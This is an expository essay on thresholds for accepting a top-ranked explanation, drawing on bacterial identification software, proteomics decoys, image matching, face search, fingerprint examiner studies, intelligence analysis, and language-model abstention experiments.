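Ordinary decision theory can already set the threshold from the losses, and a Bayesian would say it makes the margin unnecessary too. In the paper's example, two competing diagnoses have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If the wrong treatment has a loss of 100 and waiting for a confirmatory test has a loss of 5, then treating the more likely disease has an expected loss of 45. Comparing the expected losses is enough to show that the doctor should wait.

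Pareschi concedes that this calculation is technically correct but makes two replies. The first is that the loss function lies outside probabilistic inference. The inference is finished once a person calculates a probability of 0.97, and it includes no rule for deciding whether 0.97 is too low for an irreversible act. In the κ–τ logic, the threshold is part of the reasoning, and "plausible but not endorsed" is one of the logic's official outputs.

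That is a sensible point about system design, since people sometimes read a high probability as permission to act, and an auditor can check a recorded threshold. But it is a weak objection to Bayesian decision theory, because people outside the logic still have to supply τ, just as people outside probability theory supply the losses. The logic changes where the number enters but doesn't make it easier to choose.

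The other reply is that the losses and probabilities may not exist in any usable form. In a new kind of crisis there are no past frequencies, and any prior can be disputed. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from quantifiable risk. Pareschi would rather suspend judgement than invent figures. He recognises that other theories handle this with a set of probabilities instead of one, but objects that they still leave the decision rule outside the inference and cannot combine explanations.

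This reply is stronger, but it also applies to the κ–τ logic. Someone who cannot say how bad a mistake would be has no obvious way to choose between a threshold of 0.85 and one of 0.95. They must also supply a weight for every hypothesis and an interaction for every pair. With rough losses, people can at least argue about the right thing, such as whether closing the wrong stations is five or fifty times as bad as waiting a week. Pareschi proposes comparing the logic with Bayesian and simpler rules on controlled tasks where the loss from committing too early can be measured, but does not report such a trial.

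## Two-part identification rules in laboratory and matching software

Pareschi reports no trial of his margin and floor on cases with known answers. Bacteriologists have run trials of comparable rules since the 1960s. They identify a bacterium from a set of test results, and each species in their database is a candidate explanation of those results. Their software compares the species with one another (a relative test), and much of it also checks how well the winner fits by itself (an absolute test). Programs that identify proteins, match photographs or search for faces also have to either accept the top-scoring candidate or withhold judgement.

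### The Colindale identification service

In 1966 the National Collection of Type Cultures, at Colindale in London, began using a computer to identify bacteria that hospital laboratories had found difficult. Willcox, Lapage and Holmes (1980), in *A review of numerical methods in bacterial identification*, describe the method. A table gives the probability that each species will test positive in each test. For an unknown strain, the program multiplies the probabilities of the observed results to get a likelihood $L_j$ for each species $j$, and divides by the total:

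$$S_j=\frac{L_j}{\sum_k L_k}$$

The program names the leading species only if its score is above 0.999. This threshold would limit errors to one in a thousand if the table were accurate, the tests were independent, all the species were equally common and every strain belonged to one of them.

In a trial on 1,028 reference strains, whose identities were already well established, the program named about 89% and got one wrong. That is a selective risk of about 0.1%, but Willcox and colleagues warn that reference strains may not resemble those that clinics send in. In routine use, the program could name only about 5% of strains from the sender's own results. The laboratory could not identify about 10% of strains by any method it had.

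The threshold sometimes prevented the program from giving a correct name. One strain scored 0.9985 for *Escherichia coli*, with the runner-up at 0.0009, so it would have passed any ordinary margin. The printout gave the percentage of *E. coli* strains that are positive in each test, and two of the sender's negative results looked odd. One was a nitrate test, in which 99% of *E. coli* strains are positive. The laboratory repeated both tests, ran two new ones and found that the sender's nitrate result was wrong. The score rose to 0.9998, and the program named *E. coli*.

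A shortlist helps when several explanations have similar scores, but even a long one can omit the right answer if the evidence contains mistakes, as happened with another strain. On the sender's 30 results, the best score was 0.39, and the ten groups on the printout together had 98.6% of the probability. The laboratory then ran 24 tests itself, and the program identified the strain as *Pseudomonas putrefaciens*, which was not among the ten. The sender had recorded a yellow pigment and a negative gelatin test, while the laboratory found an orange pigment and a positive gelatin test.

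### A strain that passes the relative test and fails the absolute one

A strain can resemble one species much more than any other and still be a poor example of it. *Classic Match*, from the Culture Collection of the University of Gothenburg (CCUG), illustrates this with three species and four tests. The table below adds a fifth test. Each entry is the probability of a positive result.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
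|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Species B | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Species C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Unknown strain | + | − | − | + | + |

On the first four tests, the likelihood of species A is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.000098$. The likelihoods of B and C are about a hundred times smaller, so A scores 0.98. CCUG notes that this would count as a "good identification", although two of the four results contradict it. The score is below the Colindale threshold of 0.999, but the fifth result raises it to 0.9998, which passes, even though two of the five results still contradict A.

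The absolute test divides A's likelihood by the highest likelihood any strain could have under A, $0.99^5 = 0.951$. This ratio, called the modal likelihood fraction, is 0.0001 here, compared with 1 for a completely typical strain. If the tests are independent, only about one strain of A in 1,000 would give two or more unexpected results out of five. Either this is a very unusual strain of A, someone misread a test, or the strain belongs to a species that is not in the table.

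Dividing by the best possible likelihood matters because some species are variable. If half the strains of a species are positive in each of five tests, even the most typical strain has a likelihood of only about 0.03.

In 1975 Gyllenberg and Niemelä built both tests into one rule. As Willcox and colleagues present it, the rule sorts strains by the score and by the fraction, with limits on the fraction that depend on the number of tests, $m$:

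| Fraction of the best possible likelihood | Score of 0.99 or more | Score below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| at least $0.8^m$ | identified | intermediate |
| between $0.7^m$ and $0.8^m$ | neighbour | neighbour |
| below $0.7^m$ | outlier | outlier |

With five tests the limits are 0.33 and 0.17, so the strain above is an outlier. The limits loosen as the number of tests grows. One unexpected result in a test where 99% of strains agree divides the fraction by 99, and a strain can then stay above the higher limit only if it has had at least 21 tests. "Intermediate" and "outlier" correspond roughly to the ambiguity and distance rejections described earlier.

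At the Colindale service, a bacteriologist applied the absolute test. The program listed any result that differed from that of at least 99% of strains of the named species, and the bacteriologist decided whether to accept the name. One strain scored 1.000000 for *Proteus rettgeri* after 51 tests, although it had failed to grow on a medium where nearly all strains of that species grow.

An absolute test can remove a noticeable share of the names. In *A frequency matrix for probabilistic identification of some bacilli*, 41 of 58 environmental isolates scored above 0.95 for some species, but only 34 were also close enough to a typical member, so the absolute test withheld seven names. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many of the seven were wrong. All 23 reference strains in the study scored above 0.995, so testing only those would have made the method look more decisive than it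 was.

### API strips

Many laboratories identify bacteria with API strips, which are plastic strips of small wells containing dried chemicals. The bacteriologist adds bacteria, reads the colour changes and converts them into a code. According to Willcox and colleagues, the 1977 version of the system based its decisions on the likelihood of the top-scoring candidate and on the ratio of that likelihood to the runner-up's. The first serves as a floor and the second as a separation margin.

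The maker's current software also reports two numbers, which bioMérieux's *API ID strips* describes as an identification percentage (the probability of the species) and a "typicity index" (how typical the results are). Erba's *ENTERO Screen*, a competing kit, gives a similar pair. bioMérieux's *API 20 E* (2019), the instructions for one of the strips, lists the possible outcomes as a single identification, a list of possible organisms, or a finding that the strain is outside the scope of the database.

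Newly discovered species are a good test of the second number, the typicality index, because the database cannot contain them. In *Listeria cossartiae sp. nov., Listeria immobilis sp. nov., Listeria portnoyi sp. nov*, the software identified new kinds of *Listeria* as species already in its database. For three of them, the index was below 1, its value for a fully typical profile. But *L. farberi* received a "very good" identification as *L. innocua*. The index can reveal an unlisted species only if that species gives unusual results in the tests on the strip. Even then, a lowered index is weak evidence, since one unexpected result was enough to lower it for *L. immobilis*. An observation from outside the strip was stronger evidence in that case, because *L. immobilis* does not break down red blood cells and the species named by the software does.

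### Score bands in mass spectrometry

Many laboratories now identify microbes by MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry. A laser vaporises material from a colony, and the instrument calculates the masses of its proteins from how long they take to fly down a tube. Software then compares the pattern of peaks with a database. *A side-by-side comparison of the new VITEK MS PRIME* gives the makers' rules for two systems.

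The Biotyper's score measures similarity to a reference pattern. A score of 2.0 or more is a high-confidence identification, 1.7 to 1.99 is a low-confidence one, and anything lower counts as no identification. If the two best matches are different species of the same genus, the result is "low consistency" even when the score is at least 2.0. This last rule works as a margin, but it depends on whether the top two names agree rather than on a minimum gap between their scores. The VITEK system reports "low discrimination" when two to four species match equally well, and no identification when more than four do.

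Biotyper cutoffs vary by version, laboratory and organism. *Assessment of MALDI-TOF MS as Alternative Tool for Streptococcus suis Identification* used an older scheme that required a score of 2.3 for a "highly probable" species. The laboratory in *Performance and workflow comparison of the VITEK MS PRIME and Bruker Biotyper* validated its own cutoffs, accepting a species at 1.7 for yeasts, 1.8 for one large group of bacteria and 2.0 for most of another. *Validation of the Mycelium Transfer Method Coupled with MALDI-TOF MS* uses 1.8 for moulds. Setting separate thresholds for separate classes matches what Fumera and colleagues recommended for farmland pixels.

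Scores tend to be lower when bacteria are identified directly from blood samples, so some researchers have accepted a score of 1.5 or 1.6. According to *Rapid Identification of Pathogens in Positive Blood Culture of Patients with Sepsis*, some of those who lowered the cutoff compensated by requiring the two or three best matches to agree.

A minimum score excludes distant mistakes better than close ones. *Decision criteria for MALDI-TOF MS-based identification of filamentous fungi* compared scores for 422 mould strains with identifications from DNA. Right answers scored clearly higher than answers in the wrong genus, but a cutoff that separated the right species from a sister species in the same genus was much harder to find.

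Specimens of species missing from the database can even score higher than ordinary misidentifications. In *Identification of Southeast Asian Anopheles mosquito species using MALDI-TOF mass spectrometry*, which used a different scoring scale, 831 of 856 mosquito spectra were matched to the right species, with a median score of 58, and thirteen to a wrong one, with a median of 29. The other twelve came from species missing from the database and scored between 32 and 48. A floor of 30 would have rejected more than half of the thirteen misidentifications but none of these twelve spectra. Raising the floor to 48 would have rejected all twelve, but also some correct identifications, the lowest of which scored 13.

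*IDBac*, a web platform for identifying bacteria from such spectra, sets no universal cutoff and reports a ranked list of the best matches. It scores the distance between spectra from 0 (identical) to 1. One marine bacterium's genome confirmed that its closest match had the right genus, even though the distance between them was 0.67.

When the evidence isn't enough to identify the species, software can sometimes give a broader answer. *Non-destructive label-free automated identification of bacterial colonies at the species level* describes a neural network that identifies colonies from images and reports the genus, family or a higher group if its confidence in the species is too low. The network withheld the species for 31 of 232 isolates. It named the genus for 15 of them, the family for 8, and only an order or class for the other 8. All 31 broader answers were right. However, all 232 isolates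 belonged to the ten species the network had been trained on, so this result is only weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar bacteria.

### Proteins and decoy sequences

Protein researchers developed a more direct way to estimate errors. They cut proteins into short chains called peptides, break each peptide into fragments in a mass spectrometer, and search a database for the sequence that would produce those fragments. SEQUEST, which Jimmy Eng, Ashley McCormack and John Yates introduced in 1994, gives each candidate a score called XCorr. It measures how well the observed peaks line up with the predicted ones, minus the agreement to expect by chance. A second number, ΔCn, measures the lead over the next candidate:

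$$\Delta C_n=\frac{X_1-X_2}{X_1}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two highest XCorr values. Researchers commonly required a ΔCn of at least 0.1 and an XCorr above a cutoff that depended on the peptide's electric charge, such as 2.2 for a charge of two. If the best candidate scores 2.5 and the next 2.4, ΔCn is 0.04, and the match fails although its XCorr is high enough. The margin can change results here because XCorr values, unlike probabilities, do not have to sum to one.

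The same fixed cutoffs gave different error rates in different experiments. A larger database offers more chances for a wrong sequence to match well by accident, and longer peptides tend to score higher whether or not the match is correct.

Researchers began adding decoys to the database, which are false sequences made by reversing or shuffling the real ones. Joshua Elias and Steven Gygi set out the method in an influential 2007 paper. Any match to a decoy must be wrong. If the database holds equal numbers of real and decoy sequences, a random wrong match is about equally likely to land on either, so the number of decoy matches above a cutoff estimates the number of wrong matches among the real sequences above it.

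In this invented example, a cutoff of 2.0 accepts 5,000 matches to real sequences and 250 to decoys, which suggests that 5% of the matches to real sequences are wrong. A cutoff of 2.5 accepts 4,000 and 40, which suggests that 1% are wrong. The stricter cutoff removes about 210 wrong matches and 790 right ones. The researcher can choose the cutoff that gives an acceptable error rate for the experiment.

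Decoys measure errors that happen by chance, but they can miss errors between similar peptides. If the true peptide is absent from the database but differs by one amino acid from a peptide that is present, the spectrum will match that peptide much better than a reversed sequence, so the error adds almost nothing to the decoy count. The error rate estimated from decoys also applies to the accepted matches as a whole, and a match that barely passes the cutoff is more likely to be wrong than one far above it.

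### Lowe's ratio test

Software that recognises an object in two photographs starts by matching small details, such as the corner of a window. It describes each detail with a list of numbers and looks for the closest description in a database. In a 2004 paper, David Lowe found that a fixed limit on the distance between descriptions worked poorly because some details are much more distinctive than others. He instead divided the distance to the closest match by the distance to the second closest, and rejected the match if the result was above 0.8.

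In his test with a database of 40,000 details, this rule eliminated 90% of the false matches and discarded less than 5% of the correct ones. It works because a false match usually has many equally good alternatives. The distance to the second-best match shows how close a wrong match can get for a given detail, so the margin, unlike a fixed floor, adjusts to each detail.

Those percentages do not give the error rate among the accepted matches, which also depends on how many matches were correct at the start. Suppose the rule discards exactly 5% of the correct ones:

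| Before the test | Correct matches kept | False matches kept | Share of kept matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 correct, 500 false | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 correct, 900 false | 95 | 90 | 49% |

Lowe could tolerate many remaining errors because his system then looked for groups of matches that gave the same position, size and angle for the object, and a false match rarely fits such a group. An investigator who endorses one explanation of one fire has no later step like this to remove a mistake.

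### Face searches with and without a threshold

A face search compares a photograph with a gallery of known people. NIST distinguishes two uses of face search, identification and investigation, in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, a continuing series of tests of commercial and academic software. In identification, the software returns only candidates whose scores are above a threshold, and may return nobody. In investigation, it returns a ranked list of a fixed length, however low the scores, and a person examines the candidates.

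The difference matters most when the person in the photograph is not in the gallery. A search that always returns 20 candidates will then return 20 wrong ones. NIST measures how well a threshold prevents this by searching for people it knows are absent and recording how often the software returns anyone. It can then compare products at the same rate of false alarms, such as 3 in 1,000 of these searches. A threshold high enough to keep false alarms this rare also makes the software miss some people who are in the gallery.

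A ranked list without a threshold misses fewer people, but it relies on the examiner to reject the wrong candidates. Police have arrested people after treating a candidate as a match. A larger gallery makes wrong candidates harder to reject, because it is more likely to contain a stranger who looks like the person in the photograph.

### Ties between near-duplicates

A small lead is uninformative if the top two entries are really the same explanation. Leucine and isoleucine, two of the building blocks of proteins, have the same mass, so swapping one for the other leaves a peptide's predicted peaks unchanged. SEQUEST's ΔCn would then be zero even for a perfect match. The remedy is to measure the lead over the next candidate that the instrument could distinguish from the first. Similarly, when Lowe's database held several pictures of one object, he used the closest match from a different object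 as the runner-up.

An analyst who asks a language model for possible causes of the warehouse fire may get "faulty wiring by the door" at 0.43, "short circuit at the entrance" at 0.41 and arson at 0.16. The top explanation falls below a threshold of 0.80 and leads by only 0.02. If the first two entries describe the same event, the analyst should merge them into one explanation with a probability of 0.84 before applying any test. Scores that are not probabilities can't be added this way, so the analyst would have to score the merged explanation again.

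Merging can also hide a difference that matters. bioMérieux's *API & ID 32 Identification Databases* lists *Listeria monocytogenes* and *L. innocua* as a combined entry. *L. monocytogenes* can cause fatal food poisoning, while *L. innocua* rarely harms anyone, so a food factory needs to know which it has. In its instructions, bioMérieux recommends supplementary tests to separate species that share an entry. Entries are safe to merge permanently only if the reader would act the same way whichever was correct.

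This kind of tie can remain even when the fit is perfect, and then raising the floor cannot break it. *Comparison of Culture-Dependent and Culture-Independent Methods for Routine Identification of Airborne Microorganisms* reports that a gene from one bacterium found in a cave matched the genus *Enterococcus* at 100%, with three species equally possible.

### Setting cutoffs for one-off events

All these fields could set their cutoffs by trial because they had thousands of similar cases and knew many of the answers. An analyst of fires, accidents or outbreaks usually has few similar cases, and few of those are solved. If a threshold produces no errors on 20 solved fires, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 solved fires without an error.

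Solved cases may also differ from unsolved ones. The Colindale laboratory set the probability of green pigment in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at only 0.10, although most strains from medical laboratories produce it, because hospitals recognised the green strains themselves and sent in the others. Likewise, fires with established causes are probably the easier ones, so a threshold that works on them may be too low for disputed fires.

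Decoys don't transfer easily either. An analyst could add invented causes to the list and count how often one comes first, but an obviously invented cause will rarely win, and the low count would then make the ranking look more reliable than it is. A better check, modelled on NIST's searches for absent people, is to take solved cases, delete the true cause from each list and rank what is left. Every endorsement is then a mistake, and the share of cases in which the floor prevents one shows how well it guards against an unlisted explanation. Even 20 cases could be enough to show that a floor almost never works.

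The Colindale printouts also listed the results that would be surprising if the leading species were correct. Making such a list requires no past cases, so a fire investigator can make one for arson and check those observations first, as the laboratory did when it repeated the nitrate test.

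## Experiments with human judges facing close alternatives

Laboratory software applies the same cutoff to every case, but a person ranking explanations usually has no written cutoff and endorses the top-ranked one once they feel sure enough. Experiments can show what that feeling depends on and how often people are wrong when they act on it.

### Confidence among three alternatives

The leading theory in psychology is that confidence tracks the probability that the chosen answer is right. Most of the evidence for it came from tasks with two options, where a more probable top option always has a larger lead over the other. Those tasks therefore couldn't show whether people were responding to the top option's probability or to its lead. Li and Ma (2020) separated the two by adding a third option in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence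 hypothesis*.

Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots and a single black dot. The dots stood for people seen from above, in three groups wearing different shirts. Participants judged which group the black dot belonged to, then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Moving the clouds and the black dot changed how probable each group was.

Li and Ma compared three models of confidence. In the Max model, it depends on the probability of the chosen group. In the Difference model, it depends on the lead over the next-best group. In the Entropy model, it falls as the probabilities become more spread out over all three. These two invented cases show how the models disagree:

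| Probabilities | Top probability | Lead | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.45 / 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 / 0.225 / 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

The Max model predicts equal confidence in both cases. The Difference model predicts more confidence in the second, and the Entropy model predicts more in the first.

The Difference model fitted best in all three experiments, which had 13, 11 and 11 participants. On AIC, a measure of fit that penalises complicated models, it beat the Max model by 391, 541 and 100 points, and the Entropy model by more than 1,000 points each time. Participants in the third experiment learned the right answer after every trial, so the result probably isn't explained by people not knowing how often they were right. A model based on the ratio of the top two probabilities did equally well in the first two experiments and slightly worse in the third, so the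 choice between a difference and a ratio is less certain.

Li and Ma suggest that people know their own estimates are noisy. If the lead is small, another option may actually be more probable, so confidence would reflect the chance of having picked the best option. That is a good reason to hesitate over a near tie, but an explanation with a clear lead over many weak rivals can still be more likely false than true. It is therefore safer to ask a reviewer how likely the leading explanation is to be false than how confident they feel.

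*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on how people form judgements, cites computational work suggesting that people choosing among many options stop collecting evidence once the best option is far enough ahead of the next best.

It is uncertain whether these results carry over to explanations. In the experiment, the three clouds stayed on the screen, the true group was always among them, and participants had to choose one. A fire investigator, by contrast, has to work out how well each cause fits, may have left the true cause off the list, and can withhold judgement.

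### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners can withhold judgement too. They compare a latent print, left by accident at a scene, with a clear print from a known person. They either set the latent aside as having no value or report an identification (the same finger made both prints), an exclusion (different fingers made them) or an inconclusive result. They rely on expertise and have no numerical standard.

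Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, ran the first large test of how accurately examiners match latent fingerprints. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. The pairs from different fingers were difficult to judge and came from searches of an FBI database of 58 million people.

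The FBI has since moved to a larger database, which can produce closer lookalikes. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs from that database. The study collected 2,830 responses to pairs from the same finger and 11,394 to pairs from different fingers, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026).

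In this table, every rate is a share of all the pairs of that kind that examiners saw, and "withheld" combines inconclusive and no-value answers:

| | Ulery and colleagues | Hicklin and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger: identified | 32% | 62.6% |
| Same finger: wrongly excluded | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Same finger: withheld | 63% | 33.3% |
| Different fingers: wrongly identified | 0.1% | 0.2% |
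| Different fingers: withheld | 29% | 30.1% |

The 2011 study's headline rate of missed identifications leaves out latents the examiner had set aside, which is why it is 7.5% rather than the 5.3% given here. The false identifications came from very few people. Five examiners made all six in the 2011 study, and one participant made most of those in the 2025 study. The two studies used different prints, so the doubled rate of correct identifications doesn't show that examiners have improved.

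Examiners require more evidence to identify than to exclude. In the 2011 test, 99.8% of identifications were right but only 88.9% of exclusions were. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a culture that treats a false identification as the worse mistake. When losses are unequal in this way, it makes sense to require more evidence for an identification. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports a palm-print study with the same pattern, with 0.7% false identifications and 9.5% false exclusions.

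The examiners used different thresholds. Their coverage on same-finger pairs ranged from 15% to 64%. One examiner in the 2011 study never wrongly excluded anybody, but correctly identified only 16% of the same-finger pairs. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the disagreement among examiners to implicit individual thresholds.

Each person's threshold also moves a little. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive.

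*Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes a more direct way to locate a threshold. The researchers chose 14 pairs of prints that had split earlier examiners between "inconclusive" and "identification". They also revealed two latent prints in 13 stages and asked for a decision after each. The two prints in each of the 14 pairs came from the same finger, so these pairs can show how readily an examiner commits to an identification, but not how often an identification at that point would be wrong.

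### Close non-matches

Average error rates can hide a few very dangerous cases. A close non-match is a pair of prints from different people that share many features and differ in few. In *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, Koehler and Liu (2020) studied two such pairs in a mandatory proficiency test taken by 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. There were 17 false identifications out of 107 on one pair (15.9%) and 27 out of 96 on the other (28.1%) (Duke Law, 2020). As shares of all 125 agencies, the rates would still be 13.6% and 21.6%.

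These rates are about a hundred times those in the FBI studies. Different training may explain some of the gap, but the choice of pairs probably explains more. The two pairs show that a plausibility floor gives little protection when an innocent person's print fits very well, but they can't show how often such pairs turn up in casework, because they were picked for their resemblance. Database searches make such pairs more likely, as large galleries do in face searches. FBI examiners made an error of this kind in 2004, when they matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to the wrong man.

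The usual safeguard is a second examiner, who ideally does not know what the first one decided. In both FBI studies, no two examiners made the same false identification, so a second opinion would have caught every one. It would work less well on a close non-match, because the resemblance that misled the first examiner can also mislead the second. If 28.1% of agencies make the same mistake on a pair, two independent agencies will both make it about 8% of the time.

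### Whether an inconclusive answer can be an error

The published error rates depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. In a handwriting study by Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples from different writers. They wrongly attributed the samples to one writer 114 times, which the study reported as a false positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022) objected in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that keeping inconclusive answers in the total effectively counts them as correct. Removing them leaves 3,166 decisions and a rate of 3.6%.

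Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Kukucka* that they count inconclusive answers neither as errors nor as correct, and that Kukucka's rate was among the several they had reported. Both calculations are sound. The first gives the chance that an examiner who receives samples from two writers will falsely link them, and the second restricts this to cases in which the examiner reaches a conclusion.

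Other critics would count some inconclusive answers as errors. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, a review of the dispute, reports that Itiel Dror and Glenn Langenburg argued in 2019 that examiners should not be able to answer "inconclusive" when the prints contain enough information for a decision, because the option then becomes an "easy way out". Withholding judgement may leave a guilty person free when the prints clearly match, or an innocent person under suspicion when they clearly don't.

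Researchers know whose finger left a print, but they still have difficulty deciding whether it contains enough information for an examiner to tell. Ulery and colleagues say that no absolute criterion exists and that the best available guide is the collective judgement of experts. That guide gives different results depending on how much agreement one requires. In their study, 23% of decisions on pairs from the same finger were not identifications even though at least one other examiner had identified the pair. The figure falls to 4.8% if most of the other examiners must have identified it.

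The 2025 fingerprint study shows how much the convention matters. These rates leave out latents that examiners set aside as having no value:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate, different fingers | Error rate, same finger |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, not as errors | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| Remove them from the total | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Count them all as errors | 15.8% | 25.7% |

For pairs of prints from different fingers, examiners made false identifications in 0.2% of responses, exclusions in 69.8% and inconclusive decisions in 12.9%. If inconclusive decisions count as errors, the error rate among these three outcomes is (0.2 + 12.9) ÷ 82.9, or 15.8%.

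Counting every inconclusive answer as an error seems wrong, because it penalises an examiner for honestly withholding judgement on a smudged mark. But the other two conventions let an examiner lower the error rate by withholding judgement on every hard pair. The remedy is to report coverage alongside the error rate, separately for same-source and different-source pairs. The review similarly argues that false positive and false negative rates are unsuitable on their own when examiners can give more than two answers.

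An inconclusive answer can also be evidence. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, examiners judged whether the same gun had fired two cartridges. They answered "inconclusive" for 6.5% of same-gun pairs and 35.9% of different-gun pairs. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, about 85% of inconclusive answers would concern different guns. A jury that treats "inconclusive" as neutral would miss that it favours the defendant.

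Kukucka also wanted to count wrong answers of "probably written by the same person" as errors. Hicklin and colleagues replied that examiners use the levels of the scale to convey different strengths of evidence. Whether such answers should count as errors depends on what readers do with them. If detectives would make an arrest on "probably", the examiner has in effect endorsed an explanation. The 2011 fingerprint study included a weaker answer of this sort, an inconclusive result with corresponding features. About 81% of the pairs given that answer came from the same finger, which would help detectives looking for a suspect but is far too low for a conviction.

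### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts more often compare several explanations at once. Many learn Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method Richards Heuer developed for US intelligence. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. The analyst then adds up only the inconsistent ratings, and the hypothesis with the lowest total ranks first, however much evidence supports the others.

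Two papers report an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the analysts' written reasoning, and *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examines the probabilities they assigned.

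The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the man, and how common each of these was in each tribe. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities by assuming that the facts were independent within each tribe. The last two columns below follow from the figures in the task. The points come from one simple way to apply ACH. A tribe gets two points against it for each fact that is true of only 10% of its members, and one for any other fact that is true of fewer than half.

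| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability if shares are ignored | Points against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 33% | 7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% | 9 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% | 7 |
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 36% | 7 |

Scored this way, ACH produces a three-way tie for first and ranks the second most probable tribe last. It discards the supporting evidence and the population shares. An analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the shares would pick Acanda, the least probable tribe.

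ACH made almost no difference to accuracy. Conda was the top choice of 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH (36%) and 8 of the 24 others who reached a conclusion (33%). In the ACH group, 20 analysts gave tied ranks, compared with 3 of the 16 untrained analysts whose rankings Dhami and colleagues could assess. Only 3 analysts in the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 13 in the untrained group. Most of the ACH group also departed from the method, and only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as it requires. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training.

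The method didn't make the probabilities more coherent either. The four tribes' probabilities should sum to 1, but the sums averaged 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the other. The average error per tribe was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 50. ACH helped analysts recognise which facts were most informative, but this did not improve their probabilities.

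Such inflated totals can let an explanation reach a commitment threshold that it would miss if the probabilities summed to 1. Suppose an analyst gives four explanations 0.80, 0.45, 0.32 and 0.20, which sum to 1.77. The leader appears to reach a threshold of 0.80. Mandel and colleagues corrected totals like this by subtracting an equal amount from each probability, which would lower the leader to 0.61, below the threshold, and leave its lead at 0.35. Dividing each probability by the total instead would lower the leader further, to 0.45, and reduce its lead to 0.20.

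ACH has no rule for when a lead is large enough. The instructions in the experiment set no minimum lead and no limit on the points against the winner. They include a check of whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong. If it would, the analyst should recheck those items but is not required to withhold the conclusion. Fifteen of the 25 analysts carried out this check.

Points are also a poor basis for a margin, because they can stand for very different amounts of evidence. The man's clothing was 1.5 times as probable for a Conda as for a Dengo, which puts those tribes one point apart. His age was nine times as probable for a Conda as for an Acanda, yet that puts them only two points apart.

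The experiment did not test whether analysts knew when to withhold judgement. The most likely tribe had a probability of only 46%, so an analyst with a threshold of 80% should not have endorsed any single tribe. Reporting "Conda or Dengo", which had a combined probability of 77%, would have been more useful than giving the single name that the researchers scored as correct.

The captured man had also taken a truth serum, so the analysts could trust every fact. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability. Again, participants who used ACH did no better on several tests of coherence than those who used no technique.

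Correcting and averaging the analysts' answers helped more. Making each analyst's probabilities sum to 1 reduced the average error for the whole group from 0.23 to 0.15, and averaging the answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09. Much of this improvement came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, since anyone who gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of only 0.135. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, and averaging random answers could not have done that.

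## Experiments that ask language models to withhold an answer

The intelligence analysts had no rule telling them when to withhold a conclusion. A language model user can write such a rule into the prompt by stating how sure the model must be before it answers. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models follow these instructions, mostly with short factual questions that have agreed answers.

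### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in a hard exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. An example comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, who gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA:

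| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |

On the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly, o4-mini comes out ahead.

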